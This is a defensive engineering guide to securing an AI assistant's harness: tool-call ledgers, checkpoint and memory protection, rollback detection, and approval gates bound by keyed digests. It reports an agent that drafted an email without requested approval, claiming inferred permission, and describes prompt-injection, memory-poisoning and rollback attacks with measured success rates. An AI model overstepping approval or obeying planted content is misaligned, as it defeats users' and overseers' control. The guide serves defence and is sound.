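2. **Accept only new user content.** The harness rejects any submitted system messages, assistant messages, tool calls or tool definitions. Microsoft's *Security considerations* for AG-UI describes a trusted front end that passes on only messages with the user role and doesn't let clients add tools. It has to run on a machine that the operator controls, because a caller can alter code in her own browser.

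3. **Assign roles from the authenticated channel.** Text from the employee's login gets the user role, replies from the model provider get the assistant role, and tool output gets the tool role. System messages come only from the operator's configuration. A label inside the submitted text has no effect on its role.

4. **Match each tool call to a recorded model response.** When the model replies, the harness records each call with its identifier, session, tool and arguments. It runs a call only if it finds this record, and each record works once.

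5. **Validate the arguments against a schema**, which is a formal description of the permitted fields, types and ranges. Genuine calls need this too, because models make mistakes. If the schema allowed negative quantities, an order for four headsets with a second line for minus two would total $70 and avoid the approval limit.

6. **Authorise at the tool.** The buying tool checks for itself whether this employee may place this order. In its ADK documentation, Google points out that an agent using the user's own permissions can do only what the user could have done anyway. The permissions that users can delegate are often broader than the task requires, so Google also recommends tools that expose only the intended actions. A tool that buys catalogue items is easier to secure than one that can make any payment.

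In simplified code:

```python
def receive(request):
    user = authenticate(request)
    reject_extra_fields(request)            # only session_id and text
    session = store.load(request.session_id, owner=user)
    session.add(role="user", text=request.text)
    reply = call_model(rebuild_context(session))
    session.add_model_reply(reply)          # always the assistant role
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
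        ledger.record(session.id, call)     # the only place that adds entries
    return reply

def execute(session, call_id):
    call = ledger.find(session.id, call_id)
    if call is None:
        raise UnmatchedCall(call_id)
    schemas[call.tool].validate(call.args)
    if not permitted(session, call):        # spending check and any approval
        return refuse_or_wait(call)
    ledger.use_up(call)                     # fails if the call has already run
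    return tools[call.tool].run(call.args, acting_for=session.owner)
```

The `execute` function takes an identifier and gets the arguments from the ledger. It never reads a quantity from the request, so nobody can use a valid identifier with a different quantity. The ledger needs protection because an attacker who can write to it can make a forged call look genuine.

#### Tools that run in the browser

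Some tools have to run in the employee's browser, for example to read a file she selects. Their results come from the caller, so the harness cannot limit the caller to sending new messages. It should accept a result only if the model called that tool in this session and the call has no result yet, and it should treat the content as the employee's own input. A browser tool should not return prices, for example, because the employee could set them. Confirmation dialogs also run in the browser, and an approval needs stronger proof than a matching identifier.

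#### When the history has to leave the server

An application that stores nothing on its server can detect changes to the conversation history if the server signs the history before sending it out. The signature should cover the session identifier and the whole sequence of messages. If each message is signed separately, a caller could drop a genuine message, reorder several or copy one from another session without invalidating any signature.

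*VCT* (2026) proposes a more elaborate system of verifiable transcripts for cases where the user and the server don't trust each other. A user might invent earlier context to blame the server for a bad answer, or the server might alter its records. The system stores each question and its answer as one unit, and only after the server has returned the answer. A company running its own office assistant seldom needs this, since keeping the history on its server is simpler. A signature also doesn't make text safe to follow, because the server would sign a hostile instruction if the model repeated one from a web page.

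### One matched call and one unmatched call

Suppose the employee asks for four headsets. The harness authenticates her, loads her session and stores her text under the user role. The model replies with a call to the buying tool, which the harness records as call 17. Before executing the call, the harness finds it in the ledger and checks that the schema allows a quantity of four. The permission check holds the $140 order for approval. Once an authorised person approves it, the harness marks the call as used, and the buying tool confirms that the employee may buy equipment before placing the order. If a network error then makes the harness process call 17 again, the ledger shows that the call has been used, which prevents a second order.

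Suppose a signed-in account sends a request whose history already contains an order for two headsets, written as the assistant's tool call. The order costs $70, so the spending check alone would allow it. The harness rejects the request because it contains more than a session identifier and new text.

Suppose an old feature for importing conversations lets the forged call into the session anyway. The later check still stops it. The model never produced the call, so the ledger has no matching entry and the harness refuses to run it. The harness should not ask the model whether it made the call, because the model would see the call in its history under the assistant role and would probably answer yes.

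An unmatched call may be the result of an attack, or the harness may have crashed after storing the model's reply but before recording the call. In either case, the harness should still refuse to run the tool, log the mismatch and start a new model turn from the last history it can verify.

The buying tool's permissions limit the damage if both checks fail. If the tool acts with the employee's permissions, an attacker who forges a call can buy only what the employee could. If it uses a company account with wider rights, the attacker gains those rights.

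### Genuine calls caused by prompt injection

These checks can confirm that the model made a call, but not that anyone wanted it. Suppose a supplier's web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction to add two headsets to an order. The model then makes a real call, and the harness records it. The order goes through because the quantity is valid, the $70 total is under the limit, and the employee has permission to buy headsets.

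Wysopal describes a case from internal testing at the games company Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. Roblox's security software detected only a normal program making a normal network request. A record of the model's replies would not have helped, because the model itself had chosen to upload the files. Roblox's defences include sandboxes and network controls that can cut off access to production systems. These limit what an agent can do after a bad decision.

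*ContextLure* (2026), a study of how attackers can exploit harmless conversation history, concludes that hiding old messages from the model reduces exposure but cannot establish whether retrieved evidence justifies a tool call. It recommends checking whether an action fits the user's goal, keeping tool permissions narrow and requiring confirmation.

Tracking where content came from can help with some of these cases. Microsoft (2026) describes an optional Agent Framework feature that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and separately by how confidential it is. The labels follow the content through messages and tool results. A harness could then hold a purchase for approval if text from an outside page had influenced it, even though the model's call was genuine.

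The office assistant reads supplier pages before almost every purchase. If any untrusted text triggered an approval request, nearly every order would need one, and people would soon approve them without looking. The buying tool can instead compare each order with what the employee typed. If she asked for four headsets and the model tries to buy six, the tool should hold the order. This works for quantities and named products, but not for a request such as "get whatever the new starters need", which leaves the model to decide what to buy.

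## Protecting stored sessions, checkpoints and long-term memory

Keeping the conversation on the server prevents callers from rewriting it, but the harness then relies on whatever it reads from storage. Anyone who can edit the session database could, for example, mark an unapproved order as approved. Long-term memory is also vulnerable because the agent writes much of it, sometimes just after reading a web page that an attacker controls.

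### What the harness stores and who can write to it

A builder can start by listing every store and everyone who can write to it. For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Store | Contents | Usual writer | Less obvious writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session database | Messages, pending tool calls, approvals | The harness | Support staff with a database login |
| Cache | Recent copies of sessions | The harness | Other services on the same cache server |
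| Checkpoints | Paused runs, such as an order awaiting approval | The harness | A backup job that restores old copies |
| Vector store | Long-term memories, indexed by meaning | The agent | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Instruction files | Lasting guidance, such as an AGENTS.md file | Developers | The agent, if it can edit files |
| Shared workspace | Drafts, spreadsheets and results | Several agents | Any program with access to the folder |

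In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that the list should also include permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments. A cached login can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse, and a stored preference can silently fill in an argument of a tool call. After classifying 435 works, they concluded that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing or recovering it.

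Storage can fail in four ways:

1. Someone without permission edits a record, for example raising the purchase limit from $100 to $1,000.
2. One user or tenant gains access to another's records. A tenant is an organisation that shares an installation with others.
3. An older, once valid copy replaces the current one, which is a rollback. An expired $500 limit comes back into force.
4. False content arrives through a permitted path. The assistant reads a supplier's page and saves the memory "Finance lets Northgate orders skip approval".

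In the fourth case, the agent had permission to write, the record belongs to the right employee and the copy is the latest one, so checks for the other three failures would all pass.

### Why loading a checkpoint can run code

A checkpoint is stored as bytes, which the harness must turn back into objects such as messages and dates before a run can resume. This step is called deserialisation. Some formats describe an object by naming a function that builds it and listing the function's inputs. If the loader accepts any function name, whoever wrote the bytes can make the harness run a function of their choice. The function runs before the model is called, so standing rules and approvals have no effect. It also runs with the harness's privileges, which may include access to database passwords and every tool's credentials.

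LangGraph, LangChain's open-source library for building agents, had this flaw in its default code for saving checkpoints. The code normally used a compact binary format, but if that failed it switched to a JSON format that could rebuild objects from a named constructor. According to the maintainers' advisory, *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (OSV, 2025), a crafted payload could run arbitrary Python code when loaded. An attacker didn't need a database login. Applications were at risk if they used the default settings and saved untrusted data in their checkpoints, and agents often save what their users send. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package rebuilds only objects on an approved list.

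In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) reported unsafe object reconstruction in the binary format as well. Kodem's *CVE-2026-28277* lists that flaw as fixed in version 1.0.10 of the main LangGraph package. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported unsafe reconstruction in the JSON format again. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), the June flaw affects versions up to 4.1.0, so a team that upgraded to 3.0 after the first advisory has to upgrade again.

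GitLab's entries treat both later flaws as defence-in-depth issues because the attacker must be able to change stored checkpoint bytes. That is reasonable where the same few administrators control both the database and the harness. It is less reassuring where a support engineer or a reporting service can write to the database but can't log in to the harness's server, because the flaws turn write access to the database into access to that server.

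Checkpoints are safest when they contain only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, and the loader builds only types on a short allowlist. The harness should also verify that it wrote the bytes before parsing them, since a check after deserialisation comes too late.

Another LangGraph flaw affected checkpoint searches. An application can filter checkpoints by a key and a value, such as "project" and "headsets". LangGraph's SQLite package inserted the key into the query text without validating it. An attacker who controlled the key could run arbitrary queries against the database, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025). Applications that let outsiders choose only the value were not affected. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) recorded no exploitation as of December 11, 2025.

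Version 3.0.1 of the SQLite package fixes the query flaw. The version numbers are easy to confuse, because version 3.0.0 of the general checkpoint package contains the first deserialisation fix, while version 3.0.0 of the SQLite package still has the query flaw. An application that offers its own search should accept only keys from a fixed list.

### Keeping users and tenants apart

One user's data can leak to another even when the database has no flaw. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced such leaks to pooled retrieval, in which the system searched all users' memories together and returned the closest matches regardless of owner. In tests with synthetic users, any one of three measures prevented these leaks: dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before it entered the context.

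These checks belong in code. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested leaving them to the model, which received everyone's preferences labelled by owner. The prompt described the current user's preferences as authoritative and other people's as weak hints. Even without an attack, agents sometimes applied the wrong person's preferences, such as another user's choice of business-class flights or naming convention for code. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines a more serious version of the problem, in which an agent uses one person's account for somebody else.

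The owner label works well when the harness uses it to filter memories, but it is useless as an instruction to the model. If the harness removes colleagues' preferences before the model call, a colleague's preference for business class cannot lead the assistant to book it for the employee. Facts worth sharing across the company, such as a supplier's delivery times, can go in a separate store that every employee can read but only a few people can change.

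A separate encryption key for each tenant provides a second barrier. If a faulty query returns another company's record, the harness can't decrypt it with the current tenant's key. Employees of the same company share a key, so the harness still needs the owner filter to keep their records separate.

Shared workspaces are easy to overlook because the files often look separate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined the scoring code of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and found that separate attempts at a task wrote results under different names but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. The retail test in another benchmark avoided this by loading a fresh copy of its data for each trial. Each of the office assistant's runs should likewise have its own directory and read-only access to finished work from other runs.

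An agent whose memory tool is switched off can still influence later agents if they share writable files. The memory-security survey also describes agents that researchers gave misaligned goals through system prompts. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files.

### A restored file that revives a revoked reviewer

Rollback is harder to detect than tampering because every byte of the old copy is genuine. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that sends software patches out for security review. The agent's AGENTS.md file records which review service it may use.

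1. Version 1 of the file approves Reviewer-A, an outside vendor.
2. The organisation changes its mind. Version 2 revokes Reviewer-A for confidential data and sends embargoed patches only to Reviewer-B, an internal service.
3. An attacker with access to the agent's storage stops the agent and restores the saved state that contains version 1.
4. The agent restarts. A user asks it to submit an embargoed patch to the currently authorised service, and it sends the whole patch to Reviewer-A.

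Encryption doesn't prevent an attacker from replacing a stored file with an older copy, because the attacker doesn't have to read or change either one. Authenticated encryption, which also detects changes, decrypts the older copy without an error because nobody altered it. The signature on the older copy is also still valid, because the organisation did write it. Putting a version number in the file doesn't help either, since the older copy contains its old number.

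The harness needs a record of the latest version number that doesn't roll back with the file. Suppose a separate service records that the latest version is 2. If the agent restarts with version 1, the numbers differ and the harness refuses to continue. This works only if the file's signature covers its version number, since otherwise the attacker could relabel version 1 as version 2.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack ten times against DeepSeek Harness, an agent framework, and against five published defences. They also tested a "rug pull", in which a tool provider changes a tool's description after the customer has approved it. These are the numbers of trials in which confidential content leaked:

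| System | What it checks | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness alone | Nothing extra | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage | Signatures and origins of memory entries | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Agreement between lines of reasoning based on memories | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Whether tool descriptions have changed since approval | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Information flow in plans made from trusted input | 0 | 10 |
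| Tool Result Parsing | Extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Whether tools and memory match the latest recorded state | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours ElephantAgent, since Jin and colleagues designed it for these attacks and the other systems mostly address different ones. Ten trials is also a small sample. The explanation matters more than the counts. A content check would find nothing wrong with version 1, because the file contains no malicious text. In the unprotected harness, the model's own caution stopped half of the rug pulls but none of the rollbacks.

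#### Counters, digests and ledgers

ElephantAgent uses a ledger on other machines instead of a bare counter. Before each round of planning, it computes a digest of the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, transcript and notes. This short fingerprint changes if any of them change. If it doesn't match the latest entry in the ledger, the system stops the agent. Each request to the ledger includes a fresh random number that the signed answer must repeat, so an attacker can't replay an old answer.

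The digest also distinguishes between two states with the same version number. If the harness signs one version 7, crashes and then signs a different version 7, a counter accepts both, but the ledger accepts only the one it recorded. After an incident, auditors can also use the ledger's ordered history to find an earlier clean state to restore.

Updates must survive crashes too. ElephantAgent first saves a note of the intended change, then adds the new digest to the ledger, and only then changes the local files. After a crash, it compares the note with the ledger and completes the change if the ledger has advanced, or discards it if not. When a user edits an instruction file by hand, the system accepts the edit only after the user approves that exact change.

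Jin and colleagues found that this protection added 2–7% to the running time of coding tasks, after they removed variation in the model's response times. It depends on trusted execution environments, hardware features that isolate code from the rest of the machine. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent acts only on the latest legitimate state, assuming that a trusted user approved the initial state and that attackers cannot break this hardware, forge signatures or bypass the guard.

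The office assistant can use a simpler version. A small database under a separate login, which this example calls the anchor, holds the latest digest for each session:

```python
def load_state(user, session_id):
    row = database.fetch(tenant=user.tenant, owner=user.id, session=session_id)
    if digest(row.bytes) != anchor.latest(session_id):
        raise StaleOrAltered(session_id)        # do not resume
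    label = (user.tenant, user.id, session_id)
    data = decrypt(row.bytes, tenant_key(user.tenant), label)
    return parse(data, SAFE_TYPES)              # builds listed types only
```

Decryption fails if someone has moved the record from another session, because the label no longer matches. The digest check also detects moved records, as well as edits and old copies. But encryption keeps the contents secret too, and it still detects alterations if an attacker gets into the anchor.

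This version doesn't protect against someone who controls both databases. Restoring both from an ordinary backup can also defeat it, so they need separate backups. Rollback matters most for records that grant or use up authority. If somebody restores a copy of the tool-call ledger from before the headset order, call 17 becomes unused again and the harness can place a second $140 order.

### Memory poisoning

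Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper on agent failures includes a case study, led by Giorgio Severi, in which an attacker poisoned the long-term memory of an email assistant. The attack exploited how the assistant updated its memory and caused the assistant to forward sensitive internal messages. It succeeded in 40% of the initial tests and in more than 80% after a change to the assistant's prompt. Builders should therefore test for memory poisoning again after editing a prompt to make an assistant more useful.

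Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested how long planted text survives in an agent's memory. The attackers could only publish web pages. Agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash visited those pages during ordinary tasks and then worked on 20 unrelated tasks. In agents with a sliding-window memory, which discards the oldest text, ordinary injected text eventually disappeared, but Yang and colleagues' text remained in every round because the agent kept writing it back.

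Other agents searched a database of 3,000 memories for relevant entries. Copies of the planted text made up about 240 of those memories, or roughly 8%, but about 23 of the top 50 search results. The test assumed 300 rounds of exposure, far more than an office assistant would normally have to one hostile site, so the result shows what a persistent attacker might achieve. Limiting how many results can come from one source would remove most of the planted text's advantage.

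The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when agents stored their history word for word, and in about 3–15% when they condensed it into lessons. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that condensing is not a real defence. If the rate were 12% per task and tasks were independent, an agent would have a 92% chance of carrying out the attack at least once in 20 tasks (1 − 0.88^20).

#### Attacks that wait for a later request

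*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares immediate attacks with delayed ones. Its benchmark of 1,896 cases places hostile content in a tool's output during one request and tests whether that content causes harm during a later, harmless request. The content could persist in the session history, long-term memory or skills, which are procedures the agent keeps for later tasks. The tools were simulated, and fixed rules checked the agent's actions.

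These are the average success rates across seven models:

| Planted content | Same request | Session history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that lies dormant | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False facts probably work so well because the model doesn't have to follow a suspicious instruction. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool, but with a product number that the attacker had planted, and deleted the wrong item. Checking whether the tool matched the request would not have caught the error.

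A model's resistance to immediate attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to stored ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed planted instructions in 6% of the same-request tests but in 93% of those that used skills. GPT-5.4 never followed them from the session history but followed them in about 35% of the memory and skill tests. Builders therefore need to test each kind of store their agent uses.

Starting a new session doesn't remove the danger. Li and colleagues examined cases where Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory. When they gave the agent another harmless request in a new session, in the cases that had not yet caused harm, the share of successful attacks rose from 41% to 86%. Across all seven models, 52% of the tests with dormant instructions and long-term memory ended after the agent had updated its memory but before it had done anything harmful, so an operator who waits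 for visible damage would miss them.

The absolute success rates call for some caution because Li and colleagues raised them by excluding tasks that agents could not complete even when the user directly supplied the attack instruction. But the attacks also worked about 40% of the time in OpenCode with tools that actually executed, in tests of two models with 150 tasks each.

### Checking memories before the agent uses them

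The defences tested stopped some attacks, but many still succeeded. On a subset of the benchmark with four models, 31.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Warning the agent in its prompt reduced this to 21.4%, and marking suspicious tool output as untrusted reduced it to 19.8%. The best defence, which also blocked unsafe updates to memory and skills, reduced it to 16.4%.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes similar filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The product strips suspected injections before saving a memory, compares explicit memory updates with what the user intended, and logs each update. Microsoft doesn't report how often these checks fail. It notes that agents usually update memory outside the user's conversation, which makes it harder to ask a person for approval.

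The company's design principles therefore call for recording the origin of a memory before saving it. An entry from the office assistant might look like this:

```yaml
text: "Northgate delivers headsets within two days"
owner: employee 204, tenant example.com
source: Northgate web page, read during call 22
status: quarantined
allowed_use: delivery estimates
expires: 2026-12-31
```

The harness should fill in every field except the text, because a model that has read a hostile page could also record a false source. While the entry is in quarantine, the assistant may mention the delivery time and name Northgate as the source, but may not treat the entry as an instruction or a company policy. The entry leaves quarantine when the employee confirms its exact wording or when code finds the same fact in a reliable company record.

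Summaries can hide where a memory came from. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for content that summarisation transforms and the agent later reuses. If any memory in a summary is quarantined, the summary should be quarantined too. Summarising trusted and untrusted entries separately prevents one supplier's page from lowering the trust level of everything else.

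Expiry limits how long an unnoticed false memory can do harm. Without it, a false memory may remain almost as effective over time. When Li and colleagues delayed the triggering request by up to 20 interactions, the success rate of false facts in skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. The system must delete an expired entry along with any copies and summaries the agent made from it.

Even with quarantine, a model that has read an entry can retype a value from it into a tool call, and the harness may not be able to trace where the value came from. To prevent this, the harness has to keep unconfirmed memories away from the model that chooses the actions.

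### What PerMIT proves and assumes

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that trusts only what the user typed and the exact values that somebody has confirmed. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted memories. The main model receives opaque handles that stand in for the memories, and can choose what to do with them without seeing the contents. When the main model needs the contents or needs to pass a handle to a sensitive tool, the system shows a person or a checking model the exact value, its source and the user's instruction, and asks for confirmation.

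Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, action integrity, guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is an exact value that the user either typed or confirmed for that tool. So if a planted memory contains a false delivery address, the address cannot reach the buying tool until the user confirms it.

The second theorem, reasoning integrity, limits what hidden memories can do indirectly. Take two runs with the same starting view, user input, schedule and random choices, but different untrusted memories. Let DT be the complete record of what the confirmation interface displayed and what the reviewer decided, and let Beh be the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

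DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

An attacker can't change the agent's behaviour through memory without also changing that record. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user core of both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Until the paper is published, the proof files are available only on request.

The theorems assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored entries cannot change, that the display shows the real value and that every confirmation is correct. A confirmation remains valid for the same value and tool, whatever the task, date or argument position. If the employee confirms "40" as a quantity for the buying tool, the number could later reach a different field of that tool without another check.

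Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of delayed memory attacks. With ordinary retrieval and no defence, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 80%. With PerMIT, no attack succeeded when a language model handled confirmation. Even when the system accepted every request, attacks succeeded in no more than 10% of tests for any model. Much of the protection therefore came from other parts of the test setup.

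On a 100-point usefulness score, GPT-5.4 fell from 99 with ordinary retrieval to 79 when it used PerMIT and checked its own requests, but the other three models improved. PerMIT's reader can search memories more thoroughly than ordinary retrieval, which may explain the gains. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to fool the checking model.

#### Sharing memories between users

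PerMIT can also share memories. Each confirmation counts as an endorsement, and an entry with enough endorsements becomes available to everyone without further checks. Suppose an entry needs ten endorsements, an attacker controls three accounts, and each honest reviewer catches a false entry 80% of the time. If the reviewers err independently, the probability that all seven honest endorsers miss it is 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. If they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, the probability could be close to 20%.

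The full system also has a panel for disputed entries, which gives attackers a second route. Assuming one set of reviewer error rates, Jiang and colleagues calculate that each attempt to promote a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of success. None of the 12 entries planted in their live test got through, but 12 is too few to confirm such a limit.

### Combining the defences

PerMIT assumes that nobody alters stored entries, so it still needs the protections against tampering and rollback. Each defence leaves something for another to cover:

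| Defence | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege writers | Unauthorised writes | Misuse of accounts that need write access |
| Tenant-scoped keys | Access across tenants | Mix-ups between colleagues |
| Authenticated encryption | Altered records, and moved ones if the label names the owner | Older valid copies |
| Digest or version counter kept elsewhere | Rollback | Anything the harness itself wrote |
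| Provenance on entries | Tracing and deleting false content | Harm before anyone looks |
| Quarantine | Use of unconfirmed memories | Mistaken confirmations |
| Expiry | False or outdated memories that nobody notices | Harm before the expiry date |

The company should start by keeping the office assistant's libraries up to date, allowing few writers and putting an owner filter on every query. These steps take little work and prevent the broadest leaks. The anchor can initially cover only the rule registry, approvals and used tool calls, where an old copy could cost money. If the company doesn't have the resources to check memories, it should store fewer of them. An assistant that remembers only what employees explicitly ask it to is less convenient, but a supplier's page has far fewer chances to influence it.

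### Why a valid record can still be false

Suppose an employee tells the assistant to remember that Finance has approved Northgate Supplies. The harness signs the entry and records her as its source. A month later, Finance suspends Northgate. The entry is now false, but it still passes the signature check, because the check uses only the text, the signature and a key, and the suspension changes none of them.

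The employee could also have been wrong from the start. Two colleagues could save opposite statements about Northgate, both with valid signatures, and at most one would be true. A version counter doesn't resolve the conflict, because the latest entry may be the mistaken one. Jiang and colleagues accept the same limit for PerMIT, where trust refers to an entry's origin and authorisation, not its accuracy.

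The harness has to consult something outside the memory to find out whether the statement is true. If Finance keeps a list of approved suppliers, the buying tool should read that list when it places an order. Where no such list exists, the assistant can present the memory as a dated claim from a named person and look for an independent source. Memories saved from the same web page count as one source, however many there are.

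The buying tool's check also limits the harm from unverified memories. If the assistant's memory still lists Northgate as approved, the assistant may prepare an order that the tool then rejects. This wastes a few minutes of the employee's time, but no money goes to a suspended supplier.

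## Tying a human approval to one exact action

The buying tool can reject an order from a suspended supplier because Finance keeps a list of approved suppliers. But a person has to decide whether the company wants to spend $140 on four headsets today, since no list records that. The harness then has to make sure the decision covers only that purchase.

A confirmation gate is a point in the code where the harness holds a tool call, such as a purchase, until an authorised person approves it. A system message instruction to "ask first" makes the model likely to ask, but it doesn't block the call if the model fails to do so.

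It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these a product has. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting for each permission, but it once created an email draft without asking even though that setting was on. The browser's console showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the tag confirms that the user didn't make the decision. An unsent draft does little harm, but the same failure in a buying tool could cost money.

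Pausing for approval is also useless if the answer doesn't control what happens next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, once with an approval and once with a rejection. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action went ahead after the rejection. Three of these never checked the answer, and the fourth marked a rejected item as approved. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so 4 in 59 isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. But a reviewer who only looked for an approval step would have passed all four, because each visibly contained one. Pressing Reject and then checking whether the action happened would reveal the fault.

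### Building the gate

For the headset order, the gate needs eight steps.

1. **Resolve the real target.** The model may ask for "the usual headsets from Northgate". The harness turns this into a supplier account, a catalogue number and a current price. For a file, it works out which file the write will actually change. Some calls have no target that code can determine in advance, such as a script that downloads its own instructions. The harness should refuse those or offer a narrower tool, since the approver would only be guessing.

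2. **Show the person the effect.** Code builds the prompt from the resolved values. If the model wrote the description, a model that had misread a supplier's page would pass its mistake on to the approver.

3. **Record the exact call.** The harness stores the call and the text of the prompt. After the approval it runs this stored call and doesn't ask the model to produce it again. Deng and colleagues tested the alternative in simulated retail tasks, where three models had to make the call themselves after hearing the decision. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions but left 7 of 300 approved tasks unfinished. In one task, the model GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled an order and then asked again about a second cancellation that the person had already approved. In another, it stopped to report a price difference, which was a reasonable thing to do.

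4. **Authenticate the approver.** If the company wants a manager to approve purchases over $100, the manager has to sign in herself, and the harness has to check that her role covers this purchase. Ably's *Guide* to building approvals, from a company that sells messaging infrastructure, reads the approver's role from a signed login token before the action runs. A chat message saying that the manager agreed is only text.

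5. **Bind the approval.** The harness makes the approval valid for this call alone, in this session and for a limited time.

6. **Recheck state and permission.** An order may wait for hours, and the facts behind the decision can change. Deng and colleagues tested this in Agno, an agent framework, with a bank transfer that a person had approved on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve. The transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each of the three models.

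7. **Execute once.** The harness marks the approval as used before it contacts the supplier. If the connection then fails, it asks the supplier whether the order exists before trying again.

8. **Log the result.** The log needs separate entries for the approval and the purchase, because one can happen without the other. In tests of CrewAI, another framework, Deng and colleagues found that it recorded the approval but never resumed the approved step in 336 of 672 runs. They repeated a few dozen tasks under conditions that trigger the fault, so half is not a typical failure rate. Still, an operator who read only the approvals would have believed that all 672 actions had happened.

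Code must also handle withdrawn approvals. In another Agno test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer in a new message and approved a different one. Agno executed the old transfer before it processed the message. The assistant's harness can put every approved but unexecuted order back on hold as soon as the employee sends a new message. If she types "don't order those after all", the harness shouldn't wait for the model to interpret the message.

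### The binding as a keyed digest

A keyed digest is a fingerprint of some data that also depends on a secret key. Anyone can compute an ordinary digest of a forged approval, but only someone with the key can compute the keyed one. The usual construction is called HMAC. For an approval, the harness computes

D = HMAC(K, encode(t, a, s, p, v, e, n))

where K is the secret key and the other letters stand for these fields:

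| Field | Meaning | Value for the headset order |
|---|---|---|
| t | Tool name | buy |
| a | Normalised arguments | Northgate, headset, quantity 4, total 14,000 cents |
| s | Session | 81 |
| p | Approver | employee 310 |
| v | State version | 12 |
| e | Expiry | 15:30 today |
| n | One-time number | a long random number |

The state version is a counter that the harness increases whenever something relevant to the decision changes, such as the headset price, the purchasing rules or the supplier's status. It shouldn't count every change in the session. Otherwise an unrelated tool result would cancel the approval, and the manager would have to approve the same headsets again.

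When the approval comes back, the harness computes the digest again from the call it is about to run, the session the call belongs to and the current state version. It takes only the approver, the expiry and the one-time number from the approval itself. Suppose the manager approved the order at 15:05. This is what happens to later requests that present her approval:

| Request | Digest | Result |
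|---|---|---|
| The same order at 15:10 | Matches | The purchase runs |
| Forty headsets for $1,400 | Differs, because the quantity and total changed | Refused |
| Four headsets for $140 from another supplier | Differs, because the supplier changed | Refused |
| The same order from session 82 | Differs, because the session changed | Refused |
| The same order after Finance suspends Northgate | Differs, because the state version is now 13 | Refused |
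| The same order, first presented at 15:45 | Matches | Refused, because the approval has expired |
| The same order again at 15:12 | Matches | Refused, because the number has been used |

With a 256-bit digest, someone without the key has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of guessing the correct digest for a changed order. Changing the expiry time to 16:30 also changes the digest, so nobody can extend an approval by editing it.

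The digest can't detect a reused approval because every field is the same, so the harness has to keep a list of used one-time numbers and refuse any number already on it. The one-time number also matters when nobody is cheating. If the employee orders four more headsets at 15:20, every other field could be identical, and without a new number the earlier approval would cover an order the manager has never seen.

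In simplified code, the check looks like this:

```python
def run_approved(call_id, approval):
    held = ledger.find(call_id)               # the stored call
    expected = hmac(KEY, encode([
        held.tool, normalise(held.args), held.session_id,
        approval.approver, state_version(held),
        approval.expires, approval.number]))
    if not same(expected, approval.digest) or now() >= approval.expires:
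        return ask_again(held)
    if not may_approve(approval.approver, held) or not rules_allow(held):
        return refuse(held)
    used_numbers.add(approval.number)         # fails if already listed
    result = tools[held.tool].run(held.args)
    log.write(held, approval, result)
    return result
```

The function checks the manager's authority again because she may have changed jobs while the order was pending. It also reruns the company's rules, because an approval can satisfy the rule that required it but shouldn't override the others.

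#### Normalising and encoding the fields

Normalising means writing the same call in the same way every time. If one part of the harness writes the total as 140 and another as 140.00, the digests differ and a genuine approval fails. Writing amounts in whole cents prevents this, and a fixed order of fields and one official identifier per supplier prevent similar mismatches.

Letting two different calls produce the same digest is more dangerous than letting one call produce two different digests. Suppose the harness joins the item and the supplier with a slash. Item "A/B" from supplier "C" and item "A" from supplier "B/C" both become "A/B/C". The encoding has to be injective, meaning that different field values never produce the same bytes.

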